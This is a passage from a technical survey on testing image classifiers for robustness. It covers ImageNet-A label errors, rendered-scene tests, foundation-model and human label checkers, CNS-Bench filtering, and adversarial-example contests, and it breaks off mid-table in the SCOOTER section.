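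For dragonflies, the classifier filter cut 81,413 pictures to 8,925. Limiting repeats of the same misclassification left 1,452, from which the team chose 80. The full set has 7,500 pictures from 200 classes, many showing objects in odd positions or without their usual surroundings. DenseNet-121 classified only about 2% correctly, so the pictures were hard for more than just ResNet-50. The team estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

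A filter like this raises the share of wrong labels. If a picture tagged "dragonfly" actually shows a damselfly, a good classifier won't predict "dragonfly", so the filter keeps the picture as an apparent classifier error. If 2% of the 81,413 tags were wrong and all those pictures passed the filter, they would make up 1,628 of the 8,925 pictures that remained, or 18%.

As in a worst-case search, a better classifier leaves a higher proportion of wrong labels among the remaining pictures. If the same 2% of tags were wrong, wrongly tagged pictures would make up 17% of the remaining pictures for a classifier with a 10% error rate on correctly tagged pictures, and about 50% for one with a 2% error rate.

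*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top classifiers on part of ImageNet and found that nearly half of these supposed mistakes were acceptable answers. Selecting the final ImageNet-A images by hand reduces this problem, but only if the checkers know the classes well.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so another classifier's score of 2% on it does not measure how often that classifier would fail on newly taken photographs.

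### Estimating the label errors

Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's original test labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures showed objects from more than one class. They then estimated the errors in the newer collections using pictures for which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer.

They counted how often the two models' shared answer differed from the label. Because both models can make the same mistake, they subtracted the pair's error rate on the same ImageNet classes, measured against corrected labels. For ImageNet-A, this gives (14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541, or about 433 mislabelled test images.

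| Collection | Images | Models agree | Shared answer differs from label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |

If these estimates are right, a classifier that named every picture correctly would still lose about 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, 4.4 on ImageNet-V2, 2.3 on ObjectNet and 1.5 on ImageNet-R.

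Volkov and colleagues call the estimates lower bounds because the estimates ignore pictures on which the models disagree. But the method assumes that the models make the same mistake no more often on these collections than on ImageNet. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen to be hard for classifiers. The corrected ImageNet labels also accept any class in the picture, while the collections accept only one. Some of the 433 images may therefore show the labelled object next to an object from another class.

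Label errors explain only a small part of the low early scores. By 2026, both models gave the official label for about 3,000 ImageNet-A pictures, or 40% of the set, whereas DenseNet-121 did so for 2% in 2019.

### Why a fixed collection can be overfitted

Researchers often try many versions of a classifier on the same test images and publish the best. Suppose 100 versions each have a true accuracy of 70%. On 10,000 images, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points, and the best would score about 71.1% if their errors were independent. The extra point would disappear on new images. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) notes that an ideal test that adapts to each classifier avoids this problem.

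Recht and colleagues looked for such overfitting to the original ImageNet test set and found little. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 closely followed the line

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A classifier with 70% accuracy on ImageNet would get 57.5% on the new set, and one with 80% would get 68.6%. The ten-point difference between them grows to 11.1 points, whereas overfitting by later classifiers should have made it shrink. The result doesn't rule out overfitting that lowered every classifier's score on the new set by the same amount.

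Test photographs can also end up in training data collected from the web. Barbu and colleagues forbade training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around each picture so that people could recognise copies elsewhere. Testers remove the border before testing. When Barbu and colleagues made an exception and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on 16 ObjectNet pictures per class, its accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. They proposed collecting a new version of ObjectNet regularly.

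### Rendering scenes from object models

A renderer $R$ takes a list of settings $\theta$, such as the object's rotation, the camera position and the lighting, and computes an image $x = R(\theta)$. If the tester loads a three-dimensional model of a bus, the intended label is "bus" for every $\theta$. The tester can vary the pose, lighting or background, or partly hide the bus behind another object.

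Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, used objects from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional models sorted by class. Their renderer could also calculate how each pixel would change with each setting. Combining this with the classifier's gradient gives the direction in which to change the settings:

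$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(R(\theta), y) = J_R(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(x, y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, and $J_R$ lists how much each pixel value changes per unit change in each setting. For example, turning a lamp up by one unit might brighten one pixel by 0.1 and another by 0.3. If the loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and by 1 per unit in the second, it rises by $0.1 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.5$ in total. The search can therefore rotate an object or move a lamp realistically instead of changing pixels separately.

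A VGG-16 network recognised 98.6% of the original renderings in 12 classes. The most effective search lowered accuracy to 48.5%, and random rotations of up to 43 degrees lowered it to 58.2%. An evenly spread sample of such rotations lowered accuracy more than the search did, perhaps because the search was for small changes.

Random rotations of at most 17 degrees cut accuracy on buses from 96.9% to 4.0%. A bus turned by 17 degrees should still look like a bus, so the drop probably reflects a weakness in the classifier. The label is less certain after larger changes. Jain and colleagues measured realism with LPIPS, which gives little information about whether the class has changed.

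In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) placed ShapeNet models in scenes made with Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine. The main test set used five camera positions, five backgrounds, five surface materials, five lighting conditions and fog. A second set showed the objects in nine plastic colours. Both sets were about as hard as ObjectNet on average across 28 network configurations. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two networks trained on unlabelled images, were much more robust than ResNet-50, but they also had trouble with views from above.

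Networks did better when their predictions only had to match ShapeNet's broad classes. To use ImageNet's narrower classes, a tester has to assign each object model to one of them, and a wrong assignment mislabels every rendering of that object.

### When a rendered label fails

The tester knows which object is in a rendered scene, but people may be unable to recognise it in the picture. A renderer can count the object's visible pixels, which helps to catch pictures where the object is mostly hidden or too small. If a chair would cover 5,000 pixels but a table hides 4,000 of them, only 20% of the chair is visible. A distant computer mouse may be fully visible but cover only 60 pixels. The tester therefore needs one minimum for the visible share and another for the size in pixels.

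Volkov and colleagues' annotators had to zoom in and use the surroundings to recognise objects of a few dozen pixels. A computer mouse that small might be recognisable on a desk but not in a desert.

Counting pixels doesn't identify the angles from which an object is hard to recognize. A waste bin seen from directly above may fill the picture but look like any other round container. The networks may therefore have struggled with Leinberger's top-down views partly because the pictures were unclear. A tester could show people each object once from each angle and exclude the combinations they find unclear, whatever the background. Dim light and fog would still need a separate check.

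### Cost, realism, classes and control

| | New photographs | Rendered scenes | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Collecting and checking each picture | Obtaining and matching object models | Very little after the original photographs |
| Realism | Real scenes | Depends on models and software | Real scenes with artificial damage |
| Classes | As many as people can find and label | Only those with object models | All classes in the original set |
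| Control over single factors | Usually weak | Strong | Strong, but few kinds of change |

ObjectNet's workers earned about $10 an hour and took about 1.5 minutes per photograph, so each photograph cost about 25 cents. At that rate, all the photographs cost roughly $24,000, or 48 cents for each one the team kept, not counting the cost of checking them. A renderer can produce more pictures cheaply once the three-dimensional models exist, but Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench* that it needs a model for every class and that weather such as snow is very hard to render.

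Leinberger found that classifiers were much less accurate on renderings than on natural photographs, although Dünkel and colleagues count rendered images as realistic. A tester should compare foggy renderings with clear renderings of the same scene to separate the effect of fog from that of the artificial look.

ObjectNet offers more control than most photograph collections because it records each picture's room, orientation and viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms separately for each class and reported a 15-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst. But each class that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet has only about 41 photographs per room. For a class that the network recognises 29% of the time, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the room affects accuracy. A renderer can put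 the same object, at the same angle and in the same light, in every room, so that only the background differs.

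## Using trained models to check the label

A program can detect a change of class only if it can recognise the classes, which reconstruction-based validators can't do. Large pretrained models can recognise thousands of classes and are fast enough to check every image a test produces. But their mistakes affect the test's score, and the effect depends on whether the models check images during a search or afterwards.

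### A search that stops when the checkers reject the image

Zhang and colleagues presented Foundation Model-oriented Robustness at the ICLR conference in 2024. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. In this worst-case test, several such models act as label checkers. The search looks for the altered image that most increases the loss $\ell$ of the classifier under test, $f$, while the checkers, $h$, still give it the original label $y$:

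$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' = g(x,b),\ b < B}\ \ell(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = y.$$

Here $g$ is the image generator, $b$ is the computation spent on the image, and $B$ is the budget of 50 steps. The formula sets no limit on pixel distance. In practice, the program alters the image in small steps that raise the classifier's loss and stops as soon as the checkers reject the result. It then returns the last version that passed, or the original image if none did.

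Suppose the first 22 versions of a goldfinch picture pass, but the checkers classify the next one as another bird. The test then uses version 22. If every version passes, the test uses the last one the budget allows.

The generator, VQGAN, represents an image as a grid of codes and rebuilds the image from them. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a nine-class version of ImageNet, less than 1% of the numbers in this representation mainly controlled style. Changing only those numbers avoids wasting steps on images that the checkers will reject. This restriction cut the time to test a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 14.6 to 11.4 hours on one graphics processor.

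An image passes the label check if at least two of three models predict its original class. CLIP learned to match pictures with text from captioned web images, and it picks the class name that best fits the image. CoCa also learned from images paired with text. ConvNeXt-T-CvSt is an ImageNet classifier that its developers trained to withstand adversarial attacks.

The score is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the unaltered ones. ResNet-50 correctly classified 30.59% of the altered images and 76.26% of the unaltered ones, so its score was 30.59/76.26 = 40.11%.

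Dividing by accuracy on unaltered images keeps a classifier from scoring well just because it was accurate to begin with, but it can also reward low accuracy on those images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 57.79% and an adversarially trained one scored 66.18%. Their accuracies on unaltered images were 95.38% and 85.70%, so they classified about 55.1% and 56.7% of the altered images correctly. Most of the adversarially trained network's eight-point lead therefore came from its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

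The same experiment shows why each classifier needs its own search. The adversarially trained network scored 95.96% on images made to mislead the ordinary network, almost 30 points more than on images made to mislead the adversarially trained network itself. Testing it on a fixed set of images made for the ordinary network would have made it look nearly immune.

### Methods that did well on ImageNet-C

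Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of ResNet-50 whose training had improved their results on ImageNet-C. All of them had between 76.2% and 76.8% accuracy on unaltered images, so the division hardly affects this comparison.

| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Score in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.20% | 40.11% |
| SIN (stylised pictures) | 45.19% | 40.07% |
| ANT (adversarial noise) | 50.41% | 40.14% |
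| ANT with SIN | 52.60% | 40.77% |
| DeepAugment | 52.60% | 43.59% |
| AugMix | 48.31% | 50.68% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 58.10% | 55.56% |
| DAT (discrete adversarial training) | 68.00% | 68.66% |

ANT gained 11 points on ImageNet-C but almost nothing in the new test. SIN gained six points on ImageNet-C but nothing in the new test, even though it trains on changes of style. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these methods fit ImageNet-C too closely, which agrees with what Mintun and colleagues found with new corruptions in 2021.

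ImageNet-C was still informative, because the same two methods did best in both tests. DAT's large lead calls for some caution, though, because DAT alters its training images through a discrete code of the kind VQGAN uses, so it may have been trained on similar changes.

### Agreement with the checkers

Each altered image in this test has the label that the checking models voted for. A classifier that always agreed with the vote would therefore get a perfect score, even if the vote was wrong for some images. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe the score as a comparison with the checking models. If people did the checking, the same formula would compare the classifier with people.

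Errors in the vote favour classifiers that make the same mistakes as the checkers. If the checkers reject an image that people would still call a goldfinch, the search stops early, and the test doesn't detect the same mistake in the classifier. If they accept an image that now shows another bird, the image enters the test with the wrong label, and a classifier that still answers "goldfinch" is marked correct.

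Voting removes mistakes that the checkers make separately, but not those they have in common. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 10% of the images that have changed class. If the three err independently, the share that gets at least two wrong votes is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

But if 6% of these images mislead all three checkers for the same reason, such as a typical background, and the checkers' other mistakes are independent, about 6.5% pass all three checks.

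The search adds to this problem because it continues as long as the checkers accept the image. Suppose a picture stops looking like a goldfinch at step 30, but the checkers first reject it at step 36. The test then uses version 35, which has the wrong label. If they instead reject it at step 24, the test uses version 23 and misses six harder versions that were still valid. Every search that ends in a rejection returns an image at the edge of what the checkers accept, where their answers are least reliable. A search that uses up its budget may stop well short of that edge.

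When a checker rejects too many altered pictures, the classifier's score on the rest may be misleadingly high. Zhang and colleagues altered pictures from nine groups of animals in steps 100 times the usual size and used CLIP to check the results. CLIP rejected 52% of the altered primates but only 5% of the dogs. The ResNet-18 under test then scored 62.21% on primates, against 30.28% overall. Zhang and colleagues think that CLIP performed well on primates only when they were mildly altered, so mainly easy pictures remained. With the usual small steps, every picture had an altered version that passed. The primate score fell to 27.11%, which was still higher than the 18.09% for dogs.

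More recent evidence suggests that selecting images with one model can greatly increase the error rate of another model that checks them. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, studied images generated from prompts such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, chose the best of 16 images for each prompt. People and a vision-language model from another family then judged whether the chosen image matched the prompt. The judging model accepted 34.7% of the chosen images that people called wrong, but only 18.8% of the wrong images from another version of the generator, where no model had selected the images.

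Some of this difference may come from the generators rather than the selection. The search also differs from Zhang and colleagues' because it looks directly for images that a model accepts. But two other judging models, one from a third family and one four times as large, accepted the wrong choices similarly.

### Varied checkers and other generators

Zhang and colleagues reply that their checkers come from diverse sources, so a majority vote depends less on the faults of any one model. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this choice in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. They compared which ImageNet photographs various models classified correctly and found that models with similar training tended to fail on the same classes. Three checkers of different kinds should therefore catch more errors than three of one kind. But CLIP and CoCa are rather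 alike in this respect, and together they can outvote the third checker.

Bhatnagar combined two kinds of check, requiring an image to satisfy both the vision-language model and a program that detects objects and checks their colours. This lowered the acceptance of wrong choices from 34.7% to 11.0%, but it also lowered the acceptance of correct ones from 95.0% to 77.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with four other image generators, including two diffusion models. DeepAugment with AugMix always came first, followed by AugMix, DeepAugment, and ANT with SIN. The order of the ordinary, ANT and SIN networks varied, but their scores were always within 1.5 points of one another. Gaps that small mean little, because two sets of results with VQGAN itself differed by 1.4 to 2.0 points.

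The main ranking therefore doesn't depend on VQGAN, at least for the seven methods in this comparison, which left out DAT. But the comparison doesn't test the checkers. If they are biased towards a certain classifier, the bias could appear with every generator.

Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model trained on many datasets is a better standard than a single dataset. They assume that each dataset has a random bias, independent of the others and zero on average. Averaging over ten equally large datasets then reduces the variance to a tenth of its value for one dataset. If half of that variance came from a bias common to all ten, it would fall only to $0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55\%$ of that value. The argument also concerns the average and spread of images, so it doesn't establish that a checker labels an altered picture correctly.

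The models that check the label can also be attacked deliberately. Over 80 steps, one attack lowered CLIP's probability for the correct class from 67% to 18% and raised its probability for a chosen wrong class from 0.5% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an attack needs access to CLIP's weights, and that CLIP resists images made to fool other models.

Their evidence for this resistance is weak. They started the search from images that already contained a faint attack on the classifier under test. They reasoned that if the attack had misled CLIP, CLIP would have discarded heavily altered images and the classifier's score would have been high. They described the score as barely affected, but it rose from 57.80% to 65.79%.

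### Gradual changes of weather and style

CNS-Bench (2025), by Dünkel and colleagues, measures average-case performance on a fixed set of generated images rather than searching for worst-case ones. Trained models filter the set once, before any classifier is tested on it.

The images come from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. Dünkel and colleagues first used ImageNet photographs to teach it a new "word" for each class, so that its pictures would look more like ImageNet's. They then trained adapters, small sets of changes to the model's weights, for each combination of class and shift. A number $s$ controls how strongly an adapter acts:

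$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{adapter}}.$$

If a weight is 0.50 and the adapter's value for it is 0.04, the weight becomes 0.54 at $s = 1$ and 0.60 at $s = 2.5$. The adapter for buckets in snow adds more snow as $s$ rises. The adapter stays off during the first quarter of the denoising steps, which largely determine the layout, so the bucket roughly keeps its shape and position.

The test has 100 classes, six values of $s$ from 0 to 2.5, and 14 shifts:

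- eight styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo)
- six kinds of weather or haze (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm)

The gradual scale makes it possible to find a classifier's failure point, the smallest $s$ at which it misclassifies a given picture:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}.$$

Here $X(s)$ is the picture at strength $s$ and $c$ is its class. If a classifier recognises a fox at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5. Under snow, the number of failures grew gradually with $s$, while under the cartoon style many failures occurred at about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to answer "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. The test would count that answer as wrong, though it would not be unreasonable.

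They tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives the average accuracy over all shifts for five classifiers of similar size, all trained on the same ImageNet data.

| Classifier | $s = 0$ | $s = 1.5$ | $s = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| VMamba-B | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 88% | 79% |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| ViT-B | 87% | 82% | 69% |

ConvNeXt-B started two points ahead of VMamba-B and ended one point behind. Rankings changed more for some individual shifts. Dünkel and colleagues found that under the painting style, ViT-B lost less accuracy than the other classifiers at a low strength but more at high strengths, which a test at a single strength would not have shown.

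The scale $s$ is only roughly even. Raising it by 0.5 strengthened the intended effect, as measured by CLIP, in 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of the pictures at $s = 1$, compared with 84% at $s = 2.5$. A high failure point may therefore mean that the classifier is robust, or that the adapter had barely changed that picture.

### A filter with four checks

Strong adapters can destroy the object. Dünkel and colleagues examined pictures with snow and cartoon shifts and found that 98% still showed their class at $s = 1$, but only 84% at 2 and 71% at 2.5. Their filter makes four comparisons:

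- CLIP compares the picture with the text "A picture of a" followed by the class name.
- CLIP compares it with a text that also names the shift.
- CLIP compares its image features with those of the same picture at $s = 0$.
- DINOv2 makes the same comparison with its own features.

Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the filter removes a picture if at least two of the four scores fall below their thresholds. A cartoon fox might score badly against "A picture of a fox" but well on the other three comparisons, so the filter would keep it. Dünkel and colleagues set each threshold so that its comparison alone would catch more than 90% of the pictures that no longer showed their class.

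The filter models were not trained on ImageNet, because the test is meant for ImageNet classifiers. If ResNet-50 were the filter and removed every picture it got wrong, ResNet-50 would score 100%. Related classifiers would also score too high, because they make many of the same mistakes. Kisel and colleagues found that class difficulty was closely correlated across the ImageNet-trained classifiers in their study.

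### How a strict filter raises scores

Dünkel and colleagues compared their combined filter with one that relies only on CLIP's match between picture and text. The CLIP filter removed 90% of the bad pictures, those that had lost their class, but also 36% of the good ones. The combined filter removed 88% of the bad pictures and 12% of the good ones.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures have lost their class. Of the 800 good pictures, 500 are easy and 300 are hard. A classifier gets all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones right, and it never gives the old label to a bad picture. If each filter removes five hard pictures for every easy one, the CLIP filter removes 240 hard and 48 easy pictures, and the combined filter removes 80 hard and 16 easy ones.

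| | Bad pictures left | Good pictures left | Share that is bad | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 800 | 20.0% | 650 | 65.0% |
| CLIP filter | 20 | 512 | 3.8% | 482 | 90.6% |
| Combined filter | 24 | 704 | 3.3% | 594 | 81.6% |
| Perfect filter | 0 | 800 | 0% | 650 | 81.3% |

The combined filter keeps four more bad pictures than the CLIP filter but also 192 more good ones, so bad pictures make up a smaller share of what remains. The filters differ more in how they affect the classifier's score. Without a filter, the score is too low because the test counts the classifier's answers on bad pictures as errors. The CLIP filter makes the score too high by removing most of the pictures the classifier would have got wrong. The combined filter brings the score close to its true value, partly because its two kinds of error, keeping bad pictures and removing good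 ones, cancel out.

Dünkel and colleagues saw the same pattern with a real ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell less with CLIP filtering, and more with no filter, than it did on a set that people had helped to label. With the combined filter, it fell about as much as on the labelled set.

But most pictures in this labelled set are easy. Trained models, including DINOv2 and ImageNet classifiers, accepted 15,059 pictures as valid without a human check, and people confirmed another 1,116 that were harder for the models. If the 12% refers to all 16,175 valid pictures, the filter could have removed all the harder ones and still reached that rate. The results for ResNet-50 suggest that it did not remove them all, but they cover only two shifts.

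The finished test is also more selective than these rates imply. It uses a starting picture only if all its versions pass, so one rejected version at full strength also removes the milder ones. Of 420,000 generated pictures, 192,168 remain. People checked 300 of these and found three that no longer showed their class. This 1% is a low error rate for the labels, but the check didn't measure how many valid pictures the filter removed.

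Filtering with CLIP and DINOv2 instead of ImageNet-trained models can introduce a different bias, because CLIP and DINOv2 are also among the tested classifiers. Dünkel and colleagues list the relative corruption error, which compares a model's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's, for 43 models. The ten lowest values all belong to versions of CLIP or DINOv2. These models may really be more robust, since they were trained on very large image collections, but the filter also keeps the pictures that CLIP and DINOv2 match most easily to their class. Ranking the models again on pictures that only people had checked would separate the two explanations.

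### Vision-language models as label checkers

CLIP can only measure how well a picture fits a text. Newer vision-language models can give written answers to written questions, so a tester can ask them which class a picture shows. How well this works depends heavily on the question.

Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs, then gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the full list of 1,000 classes to choose from. Its answers matched the original labels for 76.40% of the photographs and the corrected labels for 82.36%, so it gave an unacceptable answer for more than one in six ordinary photographs. The best ImageNet classifier in the study reached 90.04% on the corrected labels. Newer models can do better. In the study by Volkov and colleagues, the answers that GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g shared were wrong far less often.

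A shorter list of classes makes the question easier but can make the check useless. Kisel and colleagues offered GPT-4o the original label and three random classes, and it chose the original label for 99.62% of 625 photographs. People had found this label wrong for 88 of them, including 33 that showed none of the 1,000 classes, so GPT-4o must have accepted nearly all of the wrong labels. For photographs with a wrong original label and a single correct class, it chose the corrected label only 52% of the time when the options included both labels. A checker choosing between a goldfinch, a truck, a teapot and a piano would accept almost any small bird as a goldfinch. The options should therefore include the classes most similar to the original.

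The answer options given to a checking model should include "none of these", because without it the model can't reliably report that an image is unrecognisable. When GPT-4o was instructed to choose from the list of classes, it picked one for about 84% of the photographs that showed none of the 1,000 classes.

A model's answer for one picture can also depend on the other pictures in the request. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten photographs at a time. It agreed with the original labels 75.78% of the time when the classes were randomly mixed, and 86.03% when all ten photographs had the same original label, because it often gave the whole batch one answer. Test generators usually produce many versions of one class in a row, so it helps to shuffle the images before checking them.

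Two other studies show that the newest models still have trouble with harder visual judgements. *VisionQ* (2026) asked 21 models to choose between the outputs of computer vision programs by a stated criterion. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the answer key 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing. It made the same choice regardless of the order of the options on only 64.7% of the questions. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) asked models to list everything relevant in a picture and found that, in the worst case, they reached only about half of human-level quality. Checking a single class label should be easier than either task.

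When a model disagrees with a human label, the label is often worth checking again. Kisel and colleagues re-examined photographs whose original labels people had already replaced, choosing those where GPT-4o disagreed with the new label. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. A tester can therefore use models to select images for people to check.

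Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, built a validator that combines several measures of how much an image has changed and learns from human labels for a selection of images. Repeated rounds of human labelling improved its average accuracy in separating valid from invalid test images by 7.5%, bringing the total improvement over the baseline methods to at least 12.9%.

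## Using people to check the label

To judge a model that checks labels, testers compare its answers with people's. They can also ask people directly what the test images show. A test that does this needs no limit on how far an image may change, because it can include any image whose class people agree on.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label and that the classifier labels differently. In terms of the labelling oracle $O$, these images form the set

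$$A_u = \{x : O(x) \neq \bot,\ O(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The definition does not include an original image or a distance, so there may be no earlier label to reuse, and people have to supply one.

Song and colleagues used a generator to make handwritten digits that misled two classifiers with proven robustness to small pixel changes. Five online workers labeled each image with a digit or "N/A", and the majority vote determined the label. The workers confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made for one classifier and 88.8% of those made for the other. They confirmed over 96% of the 8s, but only 48.3% of the 1s made for the first classifier and 57.3% of those made for the second. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were right, so the low rates for the 1s were probably due to the generated images rather than the workers.

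### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In the same year, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which human agreement replaced the norm bound. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers, who could inspect the classifier's code and weights, would submit any picture they liked. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggested new photographs, rendered scenes, edited composites and the output of generative models. An attack would succeed if every human judge saw one class and the classifier confidently gave the other.

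At least three people would judge each picture, rating separately whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle on a four-step scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". To answer "definitely", a judge would also have to be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. A picture would count only if all the judges answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object would also have to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and toys and paintings would not count.

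Requiring more agreement reduces variety, as in the stricter versions of ImageNet-V2. Suppose each judge is certain of the label for 95% of the valid images, independently of the others. Three judges will then all accept $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of them, and five will all accept only 77%. The rules on hidden parts and toys also exclude many images that people can label easily.

The first classifier to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they found an accepted picture ambiguous. Before paying the main prize, the board would also check every picture the judges had rejected, since a wrong rejection helps the defender.

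To stop classifiers from abstaining on everything, the organisers planned to test them on a private set of ordinary pictures. Brown and colleagues described the required score in two ways, as 80% accuracy and as perfect accuracy on 80% of the set. A classifier that answered every time and was wrong on a fifth of the pictures would meet only the first requirement. Under either one, a classifier could abstain on every unusual picture and still pass. Winning would therefore have shown that a classifier avoids confident mistakes, but not that it recognises birds under large changes.

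The contest began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that searched over rotations and shifts. The project's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists an ordinary network that scored 100% on unaltered pictures and 1.6% against one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a classifier that scored 100% on the unaltered pictures and against all three attacks. These scores exclude the 20% of pictures on which a classifier may abstain.

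A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness, because Brown and colleagues had already stopped both pixel attacks with a deliberately uninteresting defence that added random noise to the input and rounded the output to 0 or 1.

In April 2020, the organisers posted a notice that they were verifying the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still showed that notice in July 2024 and listed the last code change as September 2020. The full contest appears never to have started, so nobody knows whether any classifier would have lasted 90 days.

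### An ImageNet contest with human scoring

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest that did use human judges. About a hundred teams competed to mislead ImageNet classifiers. In the final round, the organisers ran the leading teams' programs on 5,000 private photographs. Five people compared each successful image with its original, voted on whether the meaning had changed, and rated the picture quality out of 5. An image scored 0 if the majority saw a change of meaning. Otherwise, its score was its average quality rating divided by 5.

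The winning team scored 2,210 points. Its reported average quality of 2.85 implies that about 3,900 of its images fooled the classifier, for an average of 0.57 points each. That average could mean that every image kept its class at middling quality, or that 57% kept it at perfect quality and the rest lost it. A test designer needs to know which happened but can't tell from the combined score.

Showing the original next to the altered image also makes label loss harder to detect. Someone who sees a yellow smear beside the goldfinch it came from knows to look for a goldfinch. The contest set no norm bound, but the winners tried L-infinity limits from 4/255 to 64/255 and kept the smallest that worked on their own set of classifiers.

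### SCOOTER: whether people notice the edit

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, presented a framework for testing whether people notice such changes. Their definition starts from a photograph with exactly one correct class, which the classifier gets right. An altered version made without a norm bound is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- People's most common label for it is the same as for the original.
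- The classifier gives it a different label.
- People don't notice the edit, in the sense that altered and unaltered images get nearly the same average rating for how real they look.

This definition excludes pictures made from scratch, which Song and colleagues' definition allows. Its third condition also excludes obvious but harmless changes such as fog, as does Laidlaw and colleagues' bound on visible changes.

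Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test with five images and a comprehension test in which they picked out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered ImageNet photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six attention checks were mixed in. Three were obviously damaged pictures, and three were pictures containing a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two checks was excluded. There were six studies, one for each attack, and in the first only 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings. Seventeen failed the colour-vision test, although all had reported normal colour vision. Some of these failures were probably due to inattention, because many people named a digit when there was none.

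The researchers allowed the average ratings of real and altered images to differ by up to 0.2 points. They chose this tolerance by repeatedly drawing 50 participants at random from the first three studies and finding that the average rating for real photographs differed from its overall value by up to 0.19. The tolerance therefore reflects how much ratings vary between groups of raters and doesn't establish how large a difference matters.

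An ordinary significance test can't show that two averages are practically the same, because it may miss a difference when there is too little data. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which has to rule out both a difference below −0.2 and one above +0.2, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and +0.2.

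| Standard error | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.2? | Ordinary test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Yes | Finds a difference |
| 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.23 | Not shown | Finds no difference |

With the smaller error, the difference is real but too small to matter. With the larger error, an ordinary test would wrongly suggest that the edits were invisible.

Across the six studies, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand pixel attacks. Three attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models. GPT-4o rated the same images on the same scale. The last column gives the share of images it rated negatively.

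| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
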